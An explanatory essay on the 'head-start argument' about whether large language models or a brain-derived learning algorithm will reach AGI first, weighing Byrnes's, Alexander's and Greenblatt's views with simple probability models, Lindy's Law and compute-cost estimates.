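# The head-start argument: whether language models will reach general intelligence before a brain-derived algorithm

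## The two contenders and the argument in outline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches a capable adult across the full range of cognitive work. No existing system meets that standard, and researchers disagree about what kind of system will meet it first. Most of the industry is working on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some researchers expect AGI to come instead from a brain-derived algorithm, a learning algorithm that copies the principles of the one in the human brain but not every biological detail. The head-start argument is that language models will reach AGI first because they already do most cognitive work and need only further improvement, while a brain-derived algorithm still has to be discovered, tested and scaled up.

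The answer matters because the two kinds of system would probably arrive in different ways. A language model learns mostly from text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can afford that, and governments can find the data centres. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI (AGI built on a brain-derived algorithm), guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that about one consumer gaming graphics card could train such a system to human level. Tens of thousands of groups could then do it once the method was known. He also guesses that brain-like AGI would go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence (an AI that works things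 out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) in two years or less. These guesses rest largely on opinions about what the brain computes. If they are roughly right, rules based on monitoring large data centres would miss the system that mattered most, and safety methods for language models might not work on it.

### How developers make a language model

*An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. To generate a sentence or a page, the software chooses one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

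Training starts from a neural network whose connection strengths, or weights, are random. For each token in the training text, the procedure computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and about 6.9 when p is one in a thousand. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

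Most companies keep the details secret, but the K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, published the whole recipe for six models, including data, code and logs. The largest has 375 billion weights. Its pre-training, the stage just described, ran on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages. This stage used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. A good part of the material was synthetic, and the team's software generated roughly 10 trillion tokens for pre-training. A middle stage continued the same prediction task on 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully and included records of AI agents at work. It also lengthened the passage the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

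The next stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) applies this to tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code that must pass its tests. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five versions of its largest model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (which included learning when to decline to answer). Each version interacted with an environment such as a search engine or a simulated customer, and a verifier scored the outcome. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model, looked for what it still did badly, and trained it further on demonstrations. All of these steps together took 13.3 days.

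Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more computing power per question and helps most in mathematics, coding and science. Developers also run the model inside a harness, which is software that feeds it tasks, stores its notes and carries out its actions, for example in a web browser. Byrnes uses "LLM" for the whole system, including tools and further training. The head-start argument depends on this broad sense, since hardly anyone proposes that text prediction alone will reach AGI.

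How much each stage contributes is disputed. In a later essay, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which pre-training raises the chance of completing a task from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, and RLVR then raises it from 0.1% to 90%. Counting each doubling of the chance as one bit, pre-training supplied 322 bits and RLVR about 10. He grants that the last 10 bits separate a useless model from a useful one. He also cites an experiment in which models without RLVR could generally solve the same problems as their RLVR-trained counterparts if they had up to about a thousand tries. *ProRL* (2025), a rival paper he cites, reports problems that the model never solved without RLVR. Byrnes considers the first result dated and the second unproven. If he is right about the proportions, language models should be strongest where people have left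 plenty of examples to learn from. If RLVR builds new competence, an automatic checker might be enough to take them well past those examples.

### What a brain-derived algorithm would be

In *Two subsystems*, part of his introductory series, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and begins life without useful content, which it acquires from experience. The Steering Subsystem is essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it does not learn from scratch. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares the newborn cortex to an untrained neural network, equally ready to learn driving or speech, and the older regions to a set of rules hard-coded by evolution.

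The older regions supply the drives. They make pain bad and eating when hungry good, so they act like the score in reinforcement learning. Byrnes writes in *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* that the brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented variation on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning". A model-based system learns to predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions, and uses those predictions to choose actions that should score well. Engineers have built such systems for games, but nobody has invented the variation that would let one learn a language, a trade and a science.

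A brain-like AGI would differ from a language model in how it learns. In pre-training, a language model learns to produce text by directly imitating the text it observes. Children also learn from other people, but they can create a grammatical language when there is none around them to copy, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes argues that a language model whose training data held no grammatical language would never produce any. A brain-like AGI would also keep learning for as long as it ran, whereas developers currently update language models in rounds, by training them further or connecting them to new databases.

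No brain-derived algorithm exists at useful scale. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and by Byrnes's own account "nobody knows how it works". There are dozens of theories about what the layers do, and they contradict one another. A correct and complete theory would be easy to recognise, because a computer running it could see, talk and reason, but only toy simulations exist so far. The brain proves that such an algorithm is possible, but that gives little idea of how long it will take to find. Researchers even disagree about whether the cortex learns from scratch. Randall O'Reilly and others accept that it does, while Steven Pinker and other evolutionary psychologists hold that evolution built specialised mental modules into it. If Pinker's side is right, engineers would have to copy more than the cortex's learning rule.

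### Where the finish line lies

Not everyone measures AGI against a capable adult. Byrnes complains that some enthusiasts treat acing *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of extremely hard academic questions, as superintelligence. His own example of what is missing is much more demanding: writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without human help. Language models have already won the race if the bar is low enough, but they are a long way from meeting Byrnes's, so any claim about the remaining distance needs to specify a threshold (the competing measures have their own section).

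### The argument in five premises

Both contenders are paradigms, or basic ways of building and training AI systems. Many models can share a paradigm while differing in detail. Language models are the incumbent, and a brain-derived algorithm is one possible challenger. The incumbent's head start is its lead in capability, money, computing power and know-how when the challenger begins.

People usually state the argument in a sentence or two. Byrnes records it as the objection that language models will reach superintelligence "before any other paradigm can even put its shoes on". The full argument, with AGI as the goal, depends on five premises.

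1. Language models already cover most cognitive tasks. Broad tests and trials on paid work bear on this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, found expert-level exam results alongside failures at counting objects in a picture, an unevenness that researchers call a jagged profile.

2. The remaining gaps yield to incremental work, such as more computing power, better data and better harnesses. The evidence is the record of how earlier gaps closed, and whether the ones still open are closing at a similar rate.

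3. Researchers must still discover a brain-derived algorithm, validate it and scale it up. The state of neuroscience bears on the discovery, and the histories of earlier inventions on the rest. Five years passed between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT. Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, points out that most of that time went into scaling up, and that the computing power is now in place for whatever comes next.

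4. The incumbent keeps improving in the meantime. Here the evidence is scores over time. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) records a rise on one coding benchmark from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. A test that close to its ceiling can register almost no further progress, so the trend has to be followed on harder ones.

5. Developers of language models will absorb useful new ideas. The history of AI bears on this, as do other industries in which a newcomer met an entrenched technology. A reader's long comment under *Foom & Doom 1* makes the case for absorption: a new paradigm would first appear in a weak version, and people would combine that version with language models to get results sooner.

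The argument depends most on its second premise. If incremental work can never close some gap, a head start of any size only brings language models to that gap sooner. Byrnes rejects this premise. He calls language models very impressive and agrees that nobody has the brain's algorithm yet, but he believes that language models will never scale to superintelligence, even if developers add images, RLVR or scaffolding (another word for the harness). In *Foom & Doom 1* he states this as a belief and declines to argue for it, so the essay shows how much depends on the premise but gives readers who accept it little reason to drop it.

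The fifth premise is ambiguous about whether the head start belongs to language models or to the companies that build them. A paradigm absorbs a new idea if developers add it to what they already have, but is replaced if they discard the old core. Alexander expects that if scaling stalls, the leading companies will spend a few months trying the alternatives they already have and then continue with whichever works. The companies would then keep their lead even though language models had lost theirs. That would make the head-start argument nearly right about which firms will matter, but wrong about what kind of algorithm the first AGI will run on.

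### Who holds which view

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of his colleagues in AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to reach general intelligence, and he includes nearly everyone at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in that group. He adds that many of them accept that the algorithms might change before superintelligence, but make forecasts as though they won't. Byrnes himself expects brain-like AGI, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he has little confidence in that range.

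Other critics want a new paradigm but don't insist that it come from the brain. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), considers language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his startup AMI. These learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. In a Seoul talk covered by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) in *The Next Generation of AI Must Understand the Real World*, LeCun granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics. But he observed that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the first AGIs will combine insights from deep learning with something else. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests,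 equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills, and favours combining deep learning with an automated search for programs that solve the task at hand.

These proposals differ in how much of the language-model approach they would abandon. Alexander pictures AI methods as a family tree, with neural networks at the root in the 1950s, modern deep learning branching off around 2010 and the transformer in 2017. LeCun would go back only as far as deep learning and start a new branch there. A brain-derived algorithm would still be a neural network, because the brain is one, and Alexander thinks it would probably use deep learning too. The five premises compare language models only with a brain-derived algorithm. Even if LeCun, Marcus or Chollet is right about the limits of language models, the first AGI might use nothing learned from the cortex.

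## A simple model of how much a head start is worth

A little arithmetic turns the five premises into a probability. Let T1 be the number of years until language models reach AGI. It equals their remaining distance from AGI, on whatever measure one chooses, divided by their rate of progress. If the best models scored 20 points below a capable adult on a test and gained 5 points a year, T1 would be four years. Let T2 be the number of years until a brain-derived algorithm reaches AGI. It is the sum of the years until someone discovers the algorithm, the years researchers need to validate it (to show that it works on more than toy problems) and the years engineers need to scale it up.

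Language models win if T1 is less than T2, provided that they can finish at all. Let q be the probability that incremental work can ever carry them across the threshold, which is what the argument's second premise asserts. Then:

P(language models arrive first) = q × P(T1 < T2)

The last term assumes that they can cross. If q is near zero, so is the product, and a lead of any size is worth almost nothing. Byrnes, who rejects the second premise, holds roughly this position, though in *Foom & Doom 1* he says he could be wrong and expects the answer "quite soon".

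### How long until the next paradigm?

Discovery time is the hardest of these inputs to estimate, because nobody can measure progress towards an idea that nobody has had. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, Alexander estimated it using only the ages of past advances. The transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning was sixteen, so his median estimate was nine more years for an advance as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. He gave a 25% chance that the first would take under three years, and the same chance that the second would take under five. He concluded that even people who think AGI requires a new paradigm should take seriously the dates predicted by those who think language models will lead to it.

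Alexander calls his rule Lindy's Law: something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. One can derive it by supposing that breakthroughs of a given size arrive at a constant average rate of λ per year, where λ is unknown. The chance of seeing none in a years is then e^(−λa). Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, begin with a prior that comes out the same whether one counts in days or decades, and add one imaginary breakthrough so that the sums give a finite answer. Together these steps give every value of λ equal weight before the evidence comes in. The chance of waiting more than t further years is the ratio of two integrals over all possible rates:

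∫ e^(−λ(a+t)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λa) dλ = a/(a + t)

This probability is one half when t = a, so the median is a. The chance that the breakthrough has already come is 25% when a/(a + t) is three quarters, which gives t = a/3. That is three years if a is nine and a little over five if a is sixteen.

The same formula has a very long tail, which Alexander mentions only briefly. A quarter of the probability lies beyond 3a, so on his figures a wait of more than 27 years for the next transformer is as likely as a wait of less than three.

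He thinks the real wait will be shorter than Lindy's Law implies. Good ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, but the field also attracts more researchers, and he thinks the two effects usually cancel, so the time between advances stays about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AI systems will soon contribute to the research too. He therefore calls the law "a useful upper bound" on the wait.

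His own dates make it look less like a bound. He lists the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network with several layers) in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017, so the gaps were 43 and 7 years. Sevilla and Erdil also give a formula for use with several past events. The chance of waiting more than another t years is (T/(T + t))^S, where S is the number of events and T is the number of years since the earliest. With three events in 59 years, the median wait is about 15 years, and there is a 25% chance that the wait is under about six. Someone who believes that the field has sped up for good can reasonably ignore the 43-year gap, but their estimate then depends on a judgement about the field's speed as well as on the dates.

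### Why age should predict anything

Age helps because it is evidence about an unknown rate. In his essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander imagines a walker who knows nothing about geysers and passes two of them. According to a sign, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. The walker should expect only the second to erupt within the hour.

If the yearly chance of solving a problem is constant and already known, the problem's age gives no further information about when it will be solved. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) collected 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. The waiting times were consistent with a constant chance of about 1% a year. Hisano and Sornette did not put much trust in this figure, because they had few data and the growing number of mathematicians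 could have hidden the true pattern.

The most thorough attack on the rule, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott popularised, comes from the physicist Carlton Caves. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves 2008) shows that the rule holds only for someone who can't identify a time scale for the thing in question. Dogs, for example, have a well-known time scale. In 1999 Caves found six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets. The rule has also had successes. By Gott's account, quoted in Caves's earlier critique (2000), he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969 and gave it a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. *How to Predict Future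 Duration from Present Age* (Kierland and Monton 2005) finds faults in Gott's reasoning but defends the idea that greater age often makes a longer future more likely.

AI paradigms are more like the Wall than like dogs, because nobody knows their natural lifespan. Alexander's use of the rule is defensible as a starting point for someone who knows nothing else. Caves advises that you usually learn more from watching how a process develops than from knowing its age. For AI, that means looking at whether progress in language models is slowing and whether anyone has a working model of the cortex.

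The rule also doesn't account for changes in the means of search. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the prime numbers in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). At the start of 2026, the age rule gave it about a 0.6% chance of being solved within a year. That November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, in a proof that runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Byrnes had used the same problem in 2025 to illustrate how a discovery can resist decades of effort and a $1 million prize. One surprise does not refute a rule about probabilities, but the cause here was plainly the new AI tools, which a rule based on the problem's age could not take into account. Researchers looking for a learning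 algorithm now have the same tools, but they may gain less from them, because a computer can check a proof line by line, while a learning algorithm has to be tested in experiments.

### A brain-derived algorithm is a narrower target

Alexander's estimate covers any advance as large as the transformer or deep learning, so LeCun's world models or Chollet's program search would count. Such an advance also need not lead to AGI within a year or two, since the transformer has not done so in nine. So by the same logic, the expected wait for a brain-derived algorithm that reaches AGI must be longer than nine or sixteen years.

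How much longer is hard to say, because there is no earlier example to date from. For something that has never happened, Sevilla and Erdil use the length of the search so far as a. If the search began with the first neural networks in the 1950s, a is about 70, so the median wait is 70 years and there is a 25% chance that the wait is 23 years or less. Even these estimates may be too short, because rules of this family typically overestimate the chance of unprecedented events, according to *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession*. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a refinement in which each calendar year counts as one attempt to build AGI and the forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first attempt, which makes the guess more explicit but doesn't remove it.

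The best reason to discount those 70 years is that, for most of them, no researcher could have afforded to test a brain-like algorithm at full size. In the 2025 comments on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader noted that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years. Another replied that about 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, cost roughly $200,000 at the time and should cost about $30,000 five years later. Even so, the second reader would not put the chance of a much better paradigm within ten years above about 25% on these grounds alone. The age rule gives a ten-year chance of 53% when a is 9, 38% when a is 16 and 12.5% when a is 70. A 25% chance corresponds to an a of 30.

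### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that T1 is four years, validation and scaling together take one year, and q is 0.8. The challenger must then make its discovery within three years to arrive first. With a = 9, the chance that it fails is 9/12, or 75%, so the probability that language models reach AGI first is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%. The other 40% is split evenly between cases where language models could never have reached AGI and cases where they could have but a challenger got there sooner. With a = 16, the probability that language models arrive first rises to about 67%.

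If validation and scaling take s years, the general formula for language models' chance of winning is q × a/(a + T1 − s), as long as T1 is longer than s. If language models are less than s years from AGI, no discovery made from today on could be validated and scaled in time, so their chance of winning is q.

The table takes the 60% case and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
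|---|---|---|---|
| q, the chance that language models can reach AGI at all | 0.8 | 30% | 75% (q cannot exceed 1) |
| T1, years until they do | 4 | 72% | 45% |
| a, the age that sets the discovery time | 9 | 48% | 69% |
| s, years of validation and scaling | 1 | 58% | 65% |

The result is most sensitive to q, which is also its upper limit. Raising a to 70, the figure for a brain-derived algorithm, increases the result only to 77%, and no discovery time can raise it above 80%. Uncertainty about T1 matters less than one might expect. If T1 is equally likely to be two years or six, the result is 62%.

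Byrnes doubts that anyone will find the next paradigm in under five years, judging by where researchers are now. If T1 were four years, language models would almost certainly get there first, as long as they could cross the threshold at all. Byrnes and the believers in the head start could agree on every date in the model and still disagree about the winner, because his q is near zero and theirs is near one.

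Anyone who applies Lindy's Law to a brain-derived algorithm should also apply it to language models. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander takes the scaling of language models to be seven years old and gets a 22% chance that the trend ends within two more years. The same calculation gives 36% for four years. If language models could never reach AGI once the trend ended, q would be about 0.64 and the answer would drop from 60% to 48%. That assumption is probably too harsh, because language models could still reach AGI later if the trend only slowed down. Alexander says he does not know what it means to assume this distribution for AI.

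Arithmetic like this can show which assumptions the conclusion depends on, but not what their values are. The 0.8 in the example is not based on evidence. A better estimate requires looking at what language models still fail to do and whether those failures are going away.

### Does the target move?

A challenger can reach AGI first without matching the incumbent, because AGI is a fixed threshold. People who make the head-start argument often add that a challenger would have to catch up with an incumbent that keeps improving, but this is mistaken as a claim about reaching AGI. If a brain-derived system matched a capable adult across all cognitive work in 2029, it would be the first AGI even if that year's language models were far better at mathematics and programming, as long as they still failed elsewhere. Improvements to language models shorten T1 only when they close the remaining gaps,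 so progress in areas where the models are already superhuman does not shorten it.

The target does move for anyone who needs funding. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to struggle for money and attention until it does things that language models can't, and the list of such things gets shorter every year. Alexander thinks the leading companies won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while language models keep improving with more computing power. This weakens his reasons for expecting a discovery soon, since a fast-growing research field helps the challenger only if some of the new researchers work on alternatives. If language models drew away enough people and money to halve the rate of discovery, a would in effect double from 9 to 18, and the incumbent's chance in the example would rise from 60% to 69%.

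*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) analyses when a lead drives rivals out altogether. In its model, two firms compete for one patent that is worth too little to pay for both research programmes, and each firm's chance of success grows with its experience. If one firm starts even slightly earlier, the other sees that it can never become the favourite and quits at once, so the first wins by default. The outcome can change when firms must make a preliminary invention before they can develop a product. The follower might make that invention first and take the lead, so staying in may be worthwhile. If past research doesn't improve the odds of discovery, no firm can get ahead.

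The contest between AI paradigms looks more like the two-stage race. Years of building language models bring developers closer to finishing them but may teach them little about how the cortex learns, so the incumbent may have hardly any lead in the search for the cortex's algorithm. The challengers are also less likely to quit than the firms in the theory, which leave because they expect to lose money. Byrnes expects the crucial work to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and publish openly, and this work costs little. A shortage of money would do more harm during validation and scaling, if those stages need large computers.

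The example has treated T1 and T2 as independent, but better language models may also speed up the search for their own successor. If language models tripled the rate of discovery, a would effectively fall from 9 to 3, and the incumbent's chance would drop from 60% to 40%. Byrnes expects far less help and compares language models to useful research software. A language model that could triple the rate would also probably be close to AGI, which would shorten T1. If T1 fell to two years, the incumbent's chance would return to 60%.

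A stall in language models would also shorten T2, by freeing money and researchers for the alternatives. But the alternatives would then speed up mainly in cases where language models were far from AGI or could never reach it. The speed-up would bring the date of AGI forward, but it would turn fewer language-model wins into losses than the same speed-up would if language models were still on course.

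## The reply that a brain-derived algorithm could overtake soon after its discovery

Byrnes raises the head-start objection to his own view in *Foom & Doom 1* and answers in a few lines that he believes language models will never reach superintelligence. He doubts that they will even complete a large project on their own. In the rest of the essay, he defends different claims: that a much better learning algorithm exists, that it would run on very little hardware, and that it would go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years.

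Those claims weaken the head-start argument only slightly. In the worked example, assuming that validation and scaling take no time lowers the chance that language models arrive first only from 60% to 55%, because most of the time needed for a brain-derived algorithm is spent discovering it. Someone could accept everything Byrnes believes about the brain, give language models an 80% chance of reaching AGI in about four years, and still expect them to arrive first. His conclusion therefore depends on his belief that language models can't reach AGI. He has never published a full case for that belief and says he doesn't plan to, but his posts contain parts of one, including an argument about continual learning (lasting improvement from experience during use) that is discussed later.

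If a brain-derived system would look useless for most of its development and then improve quickly, its poor performance today is weak evidence of how far it still has to go. This gives reason to doubt the common assumption that a technology with nothing to show must be far behind.

### The cortex as proof that another algorithm exists

Byrnes thinks that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and that developers compensate with huge amounts of computing power and patient engineering for one kind of task after another. His evidence is the human brain. With this single design, people invented farming, science and rockets, although none of these had much to do with survival on the African savannah. A person piloting a new remote-controlled robot also gets better within hours of practice, without anyone redesigning the brain.

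He contrasts this with how believers in language models imagine an AI learning to run a restaurant. They would collect emails and files from successful owners, or build a simulated restaurant for reinforcement learning, though human owners have needed neither. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the longest critical comment under the essay, agrees that the difference is real but doubts it matters much if the extra training is quick and cheap. Byrnes answers that it often isn't, and that sometimes the data don't exist.

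None of this is evidence that language models can't do the same. Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm must be fairly simple because the genome has to hold the whole design. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the entire body, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. But a short program can still be hard to work out. One reader, who put the brain's share of the genome at one megabyte, pointed out that having the code doesn't mean anyone can understand it. Greenblatt thinks the brain is much more complex than a language model's learning algorithm, even counting only the parts that learn from scratch, and expects that a version as simple as a language model would work far worse.

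Greenblatt's better objection is that an algorithm based on simple principles still has to be engineered into a working system. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to current systems took years of research and development. This is the only case so far of a learning algorithm being developed into a general-purpose AI, so it deserves some weight. Byrnes replied in a later analysis of algorithmic progress that the long series of improvements came largely from language models' dependence on data and computing power, which a brain-like system wouldn't share.

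One objection is that if such an algorithm existed, someone would probably have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential seldom make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, and causal inference, where confusion lasted for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Suitcases are a poor comparison because hardly anyone was looking for a better one, whereas by Byrnes's own account people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. Causal inference is a closer comparison, and it suggests that the algorithm could be simple to state but slow to find. It could then overtake language models soon after its discovery, but that discovery could still take a very long time.

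Some readers suspect that engineers have already found most of the brain-derived algorithm. One quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine-learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The reader also noted that several newer network designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match the transformer without substantially beating it, and inferred that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replied that the bottleneck might belong to the whole approach. That seems right, because researchers normally train these designs as they train transformers, to predict text and with the same method of adjusting weights. Comparing the designs therefore shows only the effect of changing the network, whereas Byrnes expects a different learning procedure.

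His evidence has a similar weakness. He points out that transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, improve along different curves as computing power grows, so the next paradigm may not follow the curves for language models. This comparison shows that curves can differ, but it is no reason to expect a thousandfold difference.

A reader who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, made a suggestion more favorable to language models. The reader suggested that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does, and that language models lack what the regions below it contribute. AGI would then be a language model that had absorbed some extra parts. Byrnes thinks engineers already know about most of the brain's other learning mechanisms and use the ones that help. He thinks the missing piece is the cortex's own algorithm, which would replace the language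 model's core.

### The price of a human lifetime of computation

OpenAI trained GPT-4, mostly in 2022, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to reach human level with a thousandth of that, or 2 × 10²². He doesn't defend the figure in the essay and refers readers to his earlier work. He thinks a single gaming card would be enough, given many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip, and to finish in a couple of weeks. His compute figure fits that guess, since an H100 performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations a second and ten of them would need 23 days.

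The earlier estimate of a human lifetime's computation, 3 × 10²³ operations, is fifteen times Byrnes's. That much computation cost about $200,000 in mid-2025, and Byrnes's figure comes to about $13,000 at the same price per operation. A well-funded university laboratory could afford either, so hardware costs no longer explain why nobody has a brain-like algorithm working at full size. Researchers still lack the right idea and enough money for failed attempts. A thousand full-length trials at the higher figure would cost $200 million, although researchers would presumably reject most bad ideas on small models first.

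One reader asked why the requirement should be close to a single lifetime's computation when evolution used vastly more, with far more data, to produce the brain. The commenter who had supplied the estimate gave both figures some weight, but less to evolution's because evolution searches so inefficiently. The genome's small size partly supports the lower figure, since it can't hold much ready-made knowledge and most of what an adult knows must come from experience. But it doesn't show how much computation is needed to find the algorithm, and evolution may have needed an enormous search to arrive at a design that takes little computation to run.

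Another commenter objected to counting operations at all, because the brain passes signals along a huge number of connections and graphics cards are much better at arithmetic than at moving data. The commenter estimated that matching one brain would take 5,000 modern cards, but that figure came from OpenAI's model o3 and the commenter had not checked it. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, nobody would be training brain-like AGI in a basement, the setting in the essay's subtitle, but a mid-sized company could still do it.

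Greenblatt expects the first successful versions to be far less efficient than the brain. He imagines a system that needs perhaps a thousand times a human lifetime's computation to match top experts, though it would beat them at a number of specific tasks. That would be 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or about $200 million at mid-2025 prices. He thinks someone with a large cluster would train a system that could automate big parts of AI research, and that this would happen more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The companies with the largest clusters are mostly the ones that build language models today. If Greenblatt is right, they would have a good chance of owning the first brain-like AGI, even though their language models had not reached general intelligence first.

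### Why the last stretch might be short

Byrnes estimates that a brain-like system would need between 0 and 30 person-years of research to get from "clearly relevant to AGI" to superintelligence. By his reading, language models take millions of person-years to cover the same gap in the scenario *AI 2027*. By "clearly relevant" he means that many people believe the approach will soon lead to AGI, or that it does valuable intellectual work that existing AI can't do. He allows at most two years for the system to go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent, and a single training run might pass both thresholds within the same week. This would come at the end of a wait of "probably 5–25 years", during which researchers would do most of the work with few visible results.

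Byrnes's reason is the difference between imitating people and learning from scratch. A language model acquires useful skills quickly because it copies them from text, but Byrnes thinks it is unclear how it could get much beyond existing human knowledge. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with random moves and learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to become far better than any human. A brain-like system would likewise start out knowing nothing and spend a long time being worse than a language model at everything people pay for. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would let such a system learn to use language and do original work but keep it from reaching superintelligence. Once it could do those things, developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that pool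 what they learn. Greenblatt agrees that there is plenty of room above human level.

He disagrees about how quickly a system would climb into it. AI took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and programs that relied on imitation and human rules of thumb got fairly close to the best players. For AlphaZero, Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computation was worth two to four standard deviations of human skill. He bases this partly on a training run in which its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40. Near the top of the human range, he expects the next AI systems to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations.

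The difference greatly affects the cost. Greenblatt puts a skilled player two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman one 7.5 above it, a gap of 5.5. The table applies each rate to that gap, starting from Byrnes's 2 × 10²² operations and the mid-2025 price.

| Standard deviations gained per tenfold increase | Total computation, as a multiple of the starting level | Cost |
|---|---|---|
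| 4 | 24 | $320,000 |
| 2 | 560 | $7.5 million |
| 1.2 | 38,000 | $510 million |

At AlphaZero's rates, a small company could reach superintelligence. At 1.2, it would need the budget of a leading AI laboratory, and its system would probably be impressive but not yet superhuman for a while. Nobody knows which row would apply to a brain-derived algorithm, because no such algorithm exists. Greenblatt himself suspects that making a human brain ten times larger, once the resulting problems were solved, would add about four standard deviations of IQ, which favours Byrnes's view. The calculation also leaves out improvements to the algorithm along the way.

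Games may be a misleading guide for another reason. A program that plays Go gets a perfectly reliable score at the end of each game and can lose millions of games with almost no consequence. As another reader pointed out, failed experiments in most fields do have consequences, and data are limited. A system learning to run a company or develop a drug would have to wait for customers to respond or cells to grow. Byrnes would answer that people also learn these things, and from far less experience than AlphaZero had. But then the comparison with AlphaZero adds little support, and the argument depends on the example of the brain.

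The commenters also disagreed about whether a half-finished brain algorithm would be useful. One noted that evolution improves designs by small steps, so each component of the brain's algorithm probably helped when it first appeared. If there were 20 such components, engineers might find a few, build an expensive or unimpressive AGI, and then spend years finding the rest. Another replied that engineers needn't rediscover the components in the order they evolved. People developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is added.

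Byrnes accepts that early versions would work badly, but he places them below his threshold, because an impressive system has to do things that language models and other existing methods can't. This makes his claim easier to believe but less informative. As language models improve, a brain-derived system has to be better to count as impressive, so less of its development remains after that point. If language models could do nearly everything a capable adult can, almost any system that clearly surpassed them would be close to superintelligence, whatever its algorithm.

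### Mixing the new paradigm with imitation

Greenblatt's main argument for a slower rise is that developers would not leave a brain-like algorithm to start from nothing. He argues that almost any paradigm can combine imitation with reinforcement learning, and that a brain-like system might perform better if its developers modified it to learn by imitation from the best data, using 10²⁶ operations. Combining an early version with a language model, the route to absorption described earlier, would have a similar effect. Either way, the new method would become useful at a lower level of ability, and its progress might continue existing trends.

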